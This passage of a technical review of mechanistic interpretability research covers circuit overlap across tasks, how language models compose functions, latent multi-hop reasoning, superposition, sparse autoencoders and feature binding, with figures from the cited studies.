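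For MLP layers, much of the overlap comes from treating each whole layer as one component. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP layers, and for addition prompts the top 10% of components consists on average of 23.7 MLP layers and 0.3 attention heads. The other tasks' circuits look nearly the same. Removing most of a model's MLP layers should be expected to damage every task, whether or not the tasks share a mechanism. The much larger gaps for single neurons also suggest that the layers contain parts that matter more to one task than to another.

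Neurons have the opposite problem, because the ones that matter differ greatly from prompt to prompt. With EAP-IG, the task circuit typically covers 89% of the components that matter for a single prompt, but only 4% of the neurons that matter. In Gemma 2 2B, sparse autoencoder features, which a second network learns from the model's activations, were about as specific as neurons and only somewhat more consistent across prompts.

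A unit can also recur across a task's prompts without helping the model solve the task. When Li and Subramani ablated the 256 features that IOI prompts have in common, accuracy stayed at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own most important features made the model far less likely to predict the right name. They conclude that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

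The case for real reuse is stronger for attention heads, because researchers have checked what some of them do. Merullo and colleagues identified the same roles in both tasks and correctly predicted how changing one group of heads would affect another. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) studies heads that represent the task a prompt calls for. On average, 73% of a task's heads were the same across two styles of prompt, and these shared heads produced the same outputs in both. The model often used different heads for unrelated tasks, and a head that served two tasks often produced different outputs for each.

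That last finding suggests that a head used in several tasks may not do the same thing in each. A better test would keep the facts in the prompt fixed and change only what the model has to do with them. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) uses this approach to test whether the same components respond to different facts or affect later components differently when the task changes.

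### Whether a task picks out one mechanism

All these comparisons assume that each task has one circuit. Researchers define a task by writing a dataset, and most methods average their scores over all its prompts. If the model handles some of those prompts differently from others, the resulting circuit already mixes different mechanisms.

Rai and colleagues compared the IOI variants as part of a larger test of this, which covered 32 variants of four tasks. All the variants of a task kept the same rule for the right answer. In 43 of the 136 pairs of variants across the three models, each variant's circuit worked on the other's prompts. Only one circuit did in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7. The test counted any loss of faithfulness larger than sampling noise as a failure, so the failures in many of the 86 pairs may be mild.

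Some of the losses were large. In the object-matching task, the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the contents of one box. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth, even though most people would call this one task. But a change in the prompts doesn't always change the mechanism. When the task was to complete a repeated sequence, circuits for one variant worked on the others in all nine comparisons.

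This complicates the results on specificity. If some neurons recur in only a few of a task's prompts, single neurons may be too fine a unit of analysis, or the model may use several mechanisms across the dataset. Two tasks could also overlap because some prompts in one resemble some in the other.

Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the prompts before looking for circuits. Their method scores every connection in the model separately for each prompt, clusters prompts with similar scores, and then finds one circuit per cluster. On a mixture of IOI and repeated sequences in GPT-2 small, it produced seven clusters, each containing prompts from only one task. Given the number of variants in advance, it also separated the variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit had worked on the other's prompts. The new circuits clearly worked on different variants in only four of those seven pairs, compared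 with two when the prompts were split at random. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random splitting. The method can therefore find sharp differences in mechanism but not yet subtler ones.

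## How a model applies one function to the result of another

A model can give the Spanish for the opposite of "bogus" by finding the opposite, "authentic", and then translating it as "auténtico". This is serial composition, in which the model applies one function, f, to the input x and a second function, g, to the result, giving g(f(x)).

A model can reach g(f(x)) in at least two ways. It can take a compositional route, where f(x) appears inside the model as an intermediate result, or a direct route without that step, as if it had learned "bogus" and "auténtico" as a single pair. The route matters to anyone who wants to change the model's behaviour, because replacing "authentic" inside the model should change the translation only if the model uses that intermediate result.

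### When both steps work but the combination fails

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) tests 18 tasks of this kind. The tasks include translating a word's antonym, giving the birth year of a film's director, naming the headquarters of the company that makes a product, and adding 10 or 100 to a number before doubling it. Each prompt gives ten worked examples and a new input, without naming f or g.

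The compositionality gap is the share of questions a model gets wrong among those for which it gets every separate step right. For Llama 3 3B it ranged from 20% to 100%, depending on the task. Khandelwal and Pavlick also compared more models on four of the tasks:

| Model | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 72% |
| Llama 3 405B | 39% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 74% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
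| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini (reasoning model) | 18% |

Larger models did better, but with diminishing returns, and the gap didn't shrink between Llama 3 70B and 405B. Reasoning models can write out f(x) before they answer, which probably explains much of their advantage. Some failures may have little to do with composition. When the prompt stated the task, for example "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap fell more steeply with model size, so some models had probably failed to infer the task from the examples. All of these models are at least a year old, and current ones may do better.

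### Looking for the intermediate result

To tell the routes apart, Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens, which multiplies the residual stream at a middle layer by the unembedding matrix as if that layer were the last. This ranks every token in the vocabulary. A token's score is 1 divided by its rank, so "authentic" scores 1 if it ranks first and 1/10 if it ranks tenth. The highest score across layers measures how clearly the intermediate result appears. Where the steps can also run in the other order, such as translating first and then finding the opposite, they also counted the intermediate result from that order.

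Twelve tasks had enough correct answers to analyse in Llama 3 3B. The intermediate result appeared before the answer in nearly every example of translating an antonym into Spanish, but in almost no examples of giving a director's birth year. Few examples fell in between, with 82% of all scores either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. Whether the intermediate result appeared was only weakly related to accuracy, and it also appeared in many examples the model got wrong.

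A "direct" route here means only that the logit lens found no intermediate result. The lens decodes middle layers as if they represented words the same way the last layer does, which is often untrue early in the model. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) instead used Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a second prompt and has the model describe it in words. This method identified people and places in early layers where the logit lens did not rank them near the top.

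*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces another lens, which corrects for how representations change between layers. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, this lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". They also found that the tuned lens, which learns to match the model's final output, tends to miss such intermediate results. The choice of lens can therefore make a compositional computation look direct. However, Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated their analysis with a version of Patchscopes and found broadly similar patterns.

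### What predicts the route

Khandelwal and Pavlick suspected that a model takes the direct route when its embeddings already make the combined task easy. For each task, they looked for a single vector t that turns any input into its answer:

embedding of x + t ≈ unembedding vector of g(f(x))

They fitted t on 100 examples and tested it on the rest. The better t worked on a task, the less the intermediate result appeared. In Llama 3 3B, how well t worked accounted for 65% of the variation between tasks in how much the intermediate result appeared (r² = 0.65). The average across five models was 66%. A plausible explanation is that the model learns some combinations as single relations during training and composes the others from their parts.

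The correlation is strong but is based on twelve tasks, three of which are the same antonym task in different languages. r² fell to 0.30 when Patchscopes was used in place of the logit lens. Some tasks also have a narrow range of answers. Birth years, for example, probably have similar unembedding vectors, so one t could land close to all of them without matching any film to the right year.

### Swapping the intermediate result

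Finding "authentic" in the residual stream doesn't show that the model translates it. To test this, Khandelwal and Pavlick patched activations between tasks with the same first function but different second ones. For example, the model is asked for the Spanish for the opposite of "bogus" in one run, and for the German for the opposite of "philosophical", which is "praktisch", in the other. They took the activation in which the second run's intermediate result, "practical", was clearest and inserted it into the first run. If the model composes the two functions, it should now translate "practical" into Spanish and answer "práctico".

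They measured the average effect on four possible answers in the antonym tasks, which mostly use the compositional route:

| Answer | In the example | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Original word, original language | auténtico | −0.95 |
| Original word, other language | authentisch | −0.40 |
| Inserted word, original language | práctico | +0.20 |
| Inserted word, other language | praktisch | +0.24 |

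The scores are presumably reciprocal ranks, as with the lens, because the first two drops add up to more than a probability can change.

The rise for "práctico" is the evidence of composition. The other run was translating into German, so the model must have translated into Spanish after the patch. But "práctico" rose much less than "auténtico" fell, and slightly less than "praktisch" rose. The patch therefore removed the old intermediate result much more reliably than it installed the new one. It also carried over either the finished German answer or a signal to translate into German.

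Khandelwal and Pavlick report a clear difference between the routes, though for examples on the direct route they plot the effects without quoting averages. In the two tasks about a product's company, the effects were larger for compositional examples than for direct ones, but smaller than in the antonym tasks. In arithmetic, a patch from "add 10, then double" into "add 100, then double" mainly raised the other problem's final answer, which isn't evidence of composition.

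In "compositional patching", a researcher takes the activation expected to hold the intermediate result f(x′) for one input, x′, inserts it into the model's run on another input, and checks whether the second function, g, acts on it. No single standard method has this name, but tests of this kind share the same logic. A success proves that the activation contained f(x′) in a form the rest of the model could use, and that g acted on it. It doesn't prove that the model has no direct route to the answer as well, or that it composes the functions on other inputs.

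A failure proves less, and the reason depends on what the model outputs:

- **The original answer.** The model may have taken the direct route. But the patch may also have come after g had already read f(x), or other copies of f(x) may have survived elsewhere.
- **The other problem's answer.** The patch carried a finished answer or the other task's second function, so the test cannot separate composition from copying.
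- **Something unrelated.** The patch probably damaged the computation.

A narrower patch would avoid some of these problems. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes one that swaps the amounts of two words' directions in an activation and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Swapping "Soccer" for "Rugby" made Claude Sonnet 4.5 name rugby as the sport it had thought of. In the antonym test, the same kind of swap could replace "authentic" with "practical" without also bringing in German.

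### A composition traced head by head

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, traced how a small model composes rules it has only just seen. The model has an encoder that reads the prompt and a decoder that writes the answer, each with two layers of eight heads. A typical prompt is:

B S A | A = red | B = blue | A S B = blue red

The prompt begins with the question, B S A, and ends with an example showing that S reverses the order of its two arguments. A means "red" and B means "blue", so the answer is "red blue". The symbols' meanings change from prompt to prompt, so the model can't memorise them. The model answered 98% of 2,000 new prompts correctly.

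Tang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with path patching. They found two chains of heads, one giving the output head its keys and the other its queries:

1. In the encoder, each symbol in the definitions attends to the same symbol in the question and copies its position. The A in "A = red" receives "third", and the B in "B = blue" receives "first".
2. Each colour attends to the symbol it belongs to and copies that position. Red now carries "third" and blue carries "first".
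3. In the example "A S B = blue red", each colour on the right attends to its own symbol on the left and, through another head, to S. Comparing the two positions would show that blue comes from the third place on the left and red from the first.
4. The decoder's first position attends to the first colour on the right of the example, blue, and copies "third".
5. The output head looks for a colour that carries "third" from step 2. It finds red and outputs it. The decoder then moves on to the example's second colour, which carries "first", and outputs blue.

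The composition happens in step 5. The query specifies which argument the rule takes next, and the key shows which colour fills that place in the question.

Several ablations support this account. Removing the heads in step 1 erased the position information that step 2 passes on. On the query side, Tang and colleagues found that the two heads in step 3 could carry the positions without any other encoder heads, but removing either one disrupted that information. The two heads therefore behave much like the inputs to an AND gate.

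The most convincing test swapped the positions of A and B in the values read by the step 1 head and held the output head's queries fixed. The output head's attention moved from red to blue, as the account predicts. Random damage to the model would be unlikely to move attention to blue specifically.

The trace has gaps. Tang and colleagues didn't show how the model compares positions in step 3, so the comparison is a hypothesis. The swap redirected the output head's attention but didn't fully change the model's predicted tokens, because other heads do similar work. It is also unclear whether larger models use anything like this circuit.

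### When the first answer arrives too late

Most research on composition in larger models uses chains of facts. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model can first recall John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. Researchers call this latent two-hop reasoning because the model never writes down the bridge entity, John Lennon.

Biran and colleagues built 82,020 such queries and removed those a model could still answer when "Imagine" or "performer" was left out, since these didn't require the bridge entity. Using Patchscopes, they found the bridge entity at the last word of "Imagine", or of whatever took its place in the query, in 41–78% of cases, mostly in early layers. The final answer usually appeared in later layers, at the end of the prompt.

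This order creates a problem. A transformer runs its layers once per token, so if the bridge appears in layer 12, only the layers after it can look up the second fact. If the model stores that fact in earlier layers, the bridge arrives too late. Biran and colleagues compared correct answers with failures in which the model knew both facts separately:

| Model | Layers | Bridge first appears, correct answers | Bridge first appears, failures |
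|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 |

The delay is clear in LLaMA 3 8B, but in two of the six models the bridge appeared slightly earlier in failures than in successes, so timing alone doesn't explain why these models fail.

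Their second test was back-patching, which copies an activation from a later layer into an earlier one and runs the rest of the model again. On this second run, the bridge may reach the layers that store the second fact. For 32–66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position patched, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. This is evidence that the knowledge was available, but the percentages are generous because a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs and only one has to work. Biran and colleagues don't claim that back-patching is a practical way to answer questions, because nobody knows in advance which pair to choose.

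*Back Attention* (2025) describes a similar bottleneck. The knowledge needed for the second step was in layers 20–31, but when the model failed, it had extracted information about the bridge at layer 28, so only the last few of those layers could use it. Late extraction also raised the bridge's score, and the model sometimes gave the bridge as its answer.

The cleanest evidence comes from a model trained for the purpose. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, taught an eight-layer transformer 40,000 made-up facts. They used 95% of the facts in two-step training questions and taught the other 5% only as single facts. They then tested new combinations:

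| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in two-step training | Used in two-step training | Perfect | 100% |
| Taught only singly | Used in two-step training | Improves late in training | 97% |
| Used in two-step training | Taught only singly | Near chance | 97% |
| Taught only singly | Taught only singly | Near chance | 84% |

The standard model failed only when it had learned the second fact in isolation. To check the first step, Zhang and colleagues replaced the bridge's activation at layer 5 with one for the same entity from a different fact. As training went on, the model gave the right answer after the swap more often, and its accuracy on new combinations rose at about the same time. Replacing the activation with random noise lowered performance, so the model was using the activation.

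The remaining explanation is that the second step fails. When a model recalls a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only convert it into an output. A linear map reproduces this conversion almost perfectly. In a two-step question, the upper layers have to look up the second fact themselves, and training on single facts never teaches them to do that. When Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers on the missing facts, presented as activations instead of words, the model did substantially better on the combinations it had failed.

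The looped model uses the same four layers twice, so whatever it learns for the first step is also available for the second. On natural-language questions, looped models still scored 74–79% when only the second fact had been absent from two-step training, and 62–66% when both facts had been absent. These models are small and were trained on narrow data, but a large language model is trained on many facts in many combinations and may store some of them in several layers, which would make the problem less severe.

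### Longer chains

If a model strictly follows the compositional route, each step's result should appear in a later layer than the one before. This happens in some trained models. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) trained models on questions such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of the advisor of the instructor of [name]?" Interventions on the intermediate results showed that shallower layers handled the earlier steps and deeper layers handled the later ones.

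Ordinary language models are less orderly. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, applied Patchscopes to GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on chains of two to four steps built from real facts. Even when Llama 3 8B answered each individual step correctly, it failed on 41% of the two-step chains and 59% of both the three- and four-step chains. In the four-step chains it answered correctly, the final answer was first readable at the end of the prompt at layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity was first readable at the subject's position at layer 5.6. This inversion did not appear in two-step chains.

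Liu and colleagues suggest that the model recalls likely answers from the wording of the whole question while still working through the steps. A question that ends by asking for a country's official language makes "English" a good guess before the model has identified the country. But an answer readable early may have little influence on the output. They found that corrupting early activations at the end of the prompt hurt GPT-J's answers more than corrupting the subject did. In Llama 3 8B, corrupting the subject did much more damage, so the stronger model seems to depend less on these early guesses.

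## Two meanings of "distributed representation"

When a model is translating the opposite of "bogus", a researcher who wants to find "authentic" inside it has to separate that concept from everything else in the same vector. How hard that is depends on how the network arranges its features. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, describe the simplest arrangement, a local representation, in which each unit stands for one thing. In a distributed representation, each thing involves several units and each unit helps to represent several things. Olah (2023), in a note also called *Distributed Representations*, argues that "distributed representation" covers two strategies with very different properties. One is composition, in which independent features each have their own place and combine freely, and the other is superposition, in which many items share the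 same neurons.

### Sixteen coloured shapes

Olah borrows his examples from a 1989 paper by Thorpe on how neurons might represent coloured shapes. In these examples, four colours and four shapes make 16 objects, and each neuron is either on or off.

A local code uses 16 neurons, one per object. A compositional code uses eight, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a green square turns on the "green" and "square" neurons. A dense code, the most extreme form of superposition, uses only four. These have 2⁴ = 16 on-off patterns, and the code assigns one to each object arbitrarily.

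Suppose a neuron in the next layer has to respond to some of the objects but not others. It uses a linear read-out, multiplying each input by a weight, adding up the results and firing if the total passes a threshold. The code determines which of the 65,536 possible sets of objects the neuron can pick out. For the dense code, the last two columns give the chance of success if the patterns are random.

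| Code | Neurons | Sets a later neuron can pick out | All green objects | Only the black circle and the white triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | 65,536 | Yes | Yes |
| Compositional | 8 | 6,902 | Yes | No |
| Dense | 4 | 1,882 | 5% | 27% |

The compositional code fails on the last question because the neuron's weights would have to meet two contradictory conditions. To fire for the black circle and the white triangle, the neuron needs weights for black, circle, white and triangle that add up to more than twice the threshold, but to stay silent for the black triangle and the white circle, it needs the same sum to be no more than twice the threshold. With the dense code, a neuron can pick out any single object, but usually not a property such as "green".

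The codes also differ when two objects appear at once. The local code can represent a red circle and a blue square together. The compositional code turns on "red", "blue", "circle" and "square", just as it would for a red square and a blue circle. In the dense code, 0011 and 0101 combine to make 0111, which is the code for a third object.

Olah warns that a linear probe, which researchers train to predict a property from activations, can succeed even when the code has no separate feature for that property. The local code has no separate feature for red, but a probe for "red" would work perfectly on it by adding up the four red neurons.

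### Why the two strategies compete

A group of m on-off neurons has 2^m possible patterns. If n features can appear in any combination, there are 2^n combinations, and each needs its own pattern, so n can't exceed m. If only one item can be present at a time, the network needs one pattern per item and one for "nothing", so it can represent up to 2^m − 1 items. With twenty neurons, that means up to 20 features that combine freely, or up to 1,048,575 items that appear one at a time.

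Sparsity, meaning that each feature is usually absent, allows a mixture. If at most two features are active together, the same 20 neurons have enough patterns for 1,447 features, because combinations that never occur don't need patterns. Another of Thorpe's codes works this way. Neurons A and B together mean "green", and D and E together mean "square". Colours share neurons with other colours, and shapes with other shapes, but any colour can still combine with any shape.

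Having enough patterns doesn't guarantee that a later layer can read them. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) compare how wide a layer must be for different kinds of read-out. If up to k features are active at once, the width needed for a single linear map that works for every combination grows nearly as k², while the width needed for a method that searches for the sparsest explanation of the vector grows roughly in proportion to k.

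### Toy Models of Superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that a network can learn superposition in training. Their model squeezes a list of feature values x into a smaller vector h and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. Interference occurs when two directions overlap, so that reading one feature also picks up some of the other.

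Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and the model stores h = x₁ − x₂, which is positive when only the first feature is active and negative when only the second is. ReLU recovers both features exactly unless they are active together, in which case they cancel and h is 0, just as when neither is active. With p = 5%, both are active on 0.25% of inputs, and the ReLU read-out explains 95% of each feature's variance. The best linear read-out explains only 50%, however sparse the features are. A linear probe can therefore do badly on a feature that the network stores well.

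Elhage and colleagues trained models with 20 features and a five-dimensional h. Without ReLU, the model always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. With ReLU, it did the same when features were often active, but as features became sparser, it represented more than five by letting their directions overlap.

The overlaps formed regular shapes. In models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features often came in opposite pairs, as in the example above, with half a dimension each. Elhage and colleagues measured a feature's share as:

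dimensionality of feature i = |W_i|² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

Here Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length 1. For an opposite pair this gives 1 / (1 + 1) = ½. Features arranged in triangles each had ⅔ of a dimension, and those in pentagons had ⅖. The best arrangement changed abruptly as sparsity or importance varied. The paper also showed that small networks can compute with superposed features.

This was strong evidence that superposition is possible, but Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far their results applied to real networks. There the true features are unknown, so later work has had to estimate them. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, count a layer's "effective features" from p_i, each estimated feature's share of the total activation:

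effective features = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

Five features with equal shares count as five, so in a layer of two neurons they score 2.5 features per neuron. A score above 1 indicates superposition. In toy models, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the known answer. Networks trained on algorithmic tasks scored at or below 1, probably because their inputs aren't sparse. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, the score peaked in the early MLP layers and then declined.

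Training networks to resist adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered slightly to cause errors, sometimes raised the score and sometimes lowered it. This is evidence against the simple theory that superposition makes networks vulnerable to such inputs. But the score is only as accurate as the sparse autoencoders' estimates of the features.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on a model's activations to undo superposition. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, were among the first to apply one to a language model. It turns each activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers f, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds x from them:

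f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ · (penalty on active entries of f)

Each entry of f is called a latent. Its column in W_dec is a direction in the model's activation space, and researchers interpret the latent by looking at the texts that activate it. Some versions keep only a fixed number of the largest entries instead of using a penalty. Transcoders are similar, but they are trained to predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing its activations.

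Researchers choose how many latents an SAE has, and this choice changes what the SAE finds. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes how a "math" latent in a small SAE may split into "algebra" and "geometry" latents in a larger one. General latents can also develop gaps. Suppose one latent represents animals and another represents dogs. If the dog latent's direction already includes "animal", the SAE can represent a dog with one latent instead of two, so it learns to keep the animal latent off, and a researcher would see an animal detector that doesn't activate on dogs, for no obvious reason.

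The penalty can also make an SAE merge features that the model keeps separate. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each property, while a larger one learns nine, one for each coloured shape. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are at right angles and each has an activation of 1, two separate latents have a total activation of 2. A single "blue square" latent pointing halfway between them reconstructs the input equally well with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The penalty favours this merged latent, which turns a compositional code back into a local one.

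Leask and colleagues looked for merged latents by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, a GPT-2 small SAE with 49,152 latents. The second SAE represented each direction as a combination of, on average, four out of 2,304 "meta-latents". The direction for Albert Einstein combined meta-latents for scientists, famous people and Germany, but also for words starting with a capital E. Given the explanations of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time. However, the meta-latents explained only 55% of the variance in the directions.

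Bigger SAEs reconstruct the model better, but with diminishing returns. These figures from Leask and colleagues are for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, where the residual stream has 768 dimensions:

| Latents | Average number active | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

Some of the error in small SAEs comes from missing features. In an SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the one with 768, and adding such latents to the smaller SAE tended to improve it. But doubling the number of latents from 49,152 to 98,304 lowered the error by only 0.07.

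### Whether merging is a mistake

A researcher can call "blue square" an error only if they know that the model uses "blue" and "square". Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tried to settle this in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, using a toy model whose features they chose. Each input combined one of two x features with one of two y features, and the SAEs mostly learned the pairs. A reader then pointed out, and Anders agreed, that the pairs were the main axes along which the toy data varied, so the SAEs had found real structure, and nothing in the activations favoured the features the researchers had in mind.

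*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together, no method that only learns to reconstruct the activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. If "red" sometimes occurs without "triangle", the data contain evidence for two features, but a sparsity penalty may still favour merging them. Leask and colleagues conclude that there may be no single right dictionary size and that researchers should choose one to suit the task.

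### Days on a circle

SAEs are built on the assumption that each feature is a direction and that a larger activation means more of that feature. Days of the week don't fit this well. Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that Mistral and Llama models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months too. If Monday is at angle 0 and each day is a seventh of a turn further on, the day d days after Monday has the coordinates (cos 2πd/7, sin 2πd/7). Neither coordinate is a feature by itself. The first is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so a researcher needs the second to tell those days apart.

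*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) gives evidence that Llama-3.1-8B doesn't do calendar arithmetic by rotating around a circle. Rotation would make the arithmetic easy, because adding four months is the same third of a turn from any starting month. The model answered every month question correctly when the sum stayed within the year, as in three months after June, but only 55% of them when the sum passed December. The second group includes additions of more than 12 months. For additions of up to 12, the published figures imply an accuracy of only about 67%. GPT-2 also has the circles, but Engels and colleagues found that it can't do the arithmetic at all.

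The model's output can still depend on where an activation lies on a curve, even if the model doesn't do sums by rotation. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved arrangements for days, ages, temperatures and colours in Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved activations gradually from the average for one value to the average for the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly.

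An SAE can represent a circle with a few latents that span its plane and are used for every point on it, or with many latents that each respond to a short arc. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows that the second solution can slightly lower the loss in a toy SAE, though it may use up latents that could have represented rarer features. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs trained on real models mix the two solutions.

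This can make a single latent misleading. Strengthening a "Wednesday" latent pushes the activation outwards from the circle instead of along it towards Thursday. Bhalla and colleagues suggest looking for groups of latents that tend to occur together or exclude one another. On synthetic data, this method recovered the curved shapes without labels. They consider it the best current option for real models, but unreliable because some latents respond to a mixture of things.

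### Which colour belongs to which shape

The eight-neuron code couldn't distinguish a red circle and a blue square from a red square and a blue circle. Adding vectors has the same problem, because red + circle + blue + square gives the same sum in any order. Keeping track of which features belong together is called binding. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) review several ways a network could do it.

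A network can keep two objects in separate slots by storing r = Ax + By, where x describes the first object, y describes the second, and A and B are different matrices. With x = red + circle and y = blue + square, the vector contains A·red and B·blue, so swapping the colours changes it. If A and B are random rotations, A·red and B·red barely overlap, and a later component can check whether the first object is red by measuring r along A·red. An SAE would probably learn A·red and B·red as two unrelated latents, which Wattenberg and Viégas call echo features. A researcher who removes one may leave the other active, so the direction that best predicts a behaviour may not be the best one for changing it.

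The tokens "red" and "circle" can each carry an **identifier**, and matching identifiers show that the two belong together. There is some evidence that language models do this. The identifiers only have to match each other and differ from the others in the prompt, so they could be effectively random each time. An SAE that looks for the same direction across many texts might then not find them.

The network can store the product of every entry of x with every entry of y. With 1,000 features there are a million pairs, and many would be too rare for an SAE to learn. For example, "inspiring architecture" might be too rare even if "inspiring" and "architecture" are each common enough. The evidence that real networks store such products is mixed, and a study of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, had largely negative results.

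Transformers can also point to a position. In the small model that Tang and colleagues traced, each colour carried the position of its symbol in the question. It is uncertain how common these methods are in large language models. Wattenberg and Viégas present the resulting problems for SAEs as conjectures.

### Which codes come apart

Spreading a feature over many neurons doesn't by itself make it hard to recover. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features whose directions are at right angles to each other and rotated 45° from the neurons' axes. Both neurons respond to both features, but rotating the axes back separates the features perfectly. Recovery is difficult when features overlap, when evidence is missing, or when the structure isn't a fixed direction.

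| Code | Can a researcher take it apart? |
|---|---|
| Independent features at right angles | Yes, exactly and with a linear read-out, once the directions are known |
| Overlapping features that are rarely active together | Yes, approximately, but often only with a non-linear read-out |
| Overlapping features that are often active together | Not reliably, because different combinations can produce the same vector |
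| Features that always occur together | Not from the activations alone |
| Circles and other curves | As a group of directions, but not one direction at a time |
| Objects in slots | Yes, but a method that ignores the slots finds duplicates |
| Objects with matching identifiers | Only by comparing tokens, since the identifiers may have no fixed directions |

The third row shows a limit on every method. If three features point in directions 120° apart and are equally active, their sum is zero, just as it is when none of them is active. No read-out can be used to distinguish these two cases, however large the SAE.

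Recovering the features also doesn't guarantee that their effects on the model's behaviour are additive. An SAE's decoder is linear, so removing two latents changes the reconstructed activation by the sum of the changes from removing each alone. But *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) points out that later layers can make the effects of latents reinforce, suppress or depend on one another. So even perfectly separated features can interact, as researchers have found attention heads do.

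## Many circuits in the same neurons

Superposition lets a layer store more features than it has dimensions. But a network also has to compute with those features, for example to check whether "Nobel" and "Peace" occur together. Researchers call it computation in superposition when a layer computes more functions than it has neurons. This would explain why one neuron can take part in many circuits, but it also means that the circuits interfere with one another.

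### How much noise a neuron can take

Suppose each circuit reads its input along its own random direction in a space of d dimensions. Two random directions of length 1 overlap by about 1/√d, which can be positive or negative. If k other circuits are active, each with a signal of size 1, their overlaps add k noise terms to what a circuit reads. These terms partly cancel because their signs vary, so the total noise is typically about √(k/d).

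Now let a circuit switch on when its reading exceeds 0.5. With 1,000 dimensions and a million circuits, and assuming normally distributed noise, the number of inactive circuits that switch on by mistake is:

| Active circuits | Typical noise | Threshold ÷ noise | False alarms per million circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 3.5 | 200 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 2.5 | 6,200 |

Going from 10 active circuits to 20 raises the noise by only 40% but multiplies false alarms by about 700, so every scheme in this section assumes that few circuits are active at once.

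The non-linear step makes the noise harder to manage. A linear read-out passes noise on unchanged, so positive and negative errors cancel on average. The neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes the AND of two inputs that are each 0 or 1. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, the neuron is exactly at its threshold. Noise of −0.1 then has no effect, but noise of +0.1 produces an output of 0.1, which is indistinguishable from a weak signal in the next layer. If both inputs are 0, the neuron is far below its threshold and removes noise of either sign. The effect of noise therefore depends on how close the input is to the threshold.

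### Every pair of features at once

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied a network that receives m features, each 0 or 1, and has to compute the AND of every pair. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features need 499,500 neurons. Their construction uses far fewer:

1. Connect each feature to each neuron with a small probability p and a weight of 1. Give every neuron a bias of −1, so that it outputs 0 unless at least two of its features are active.
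2. To read the AND of features a and b, average the neurons that are connected to both.

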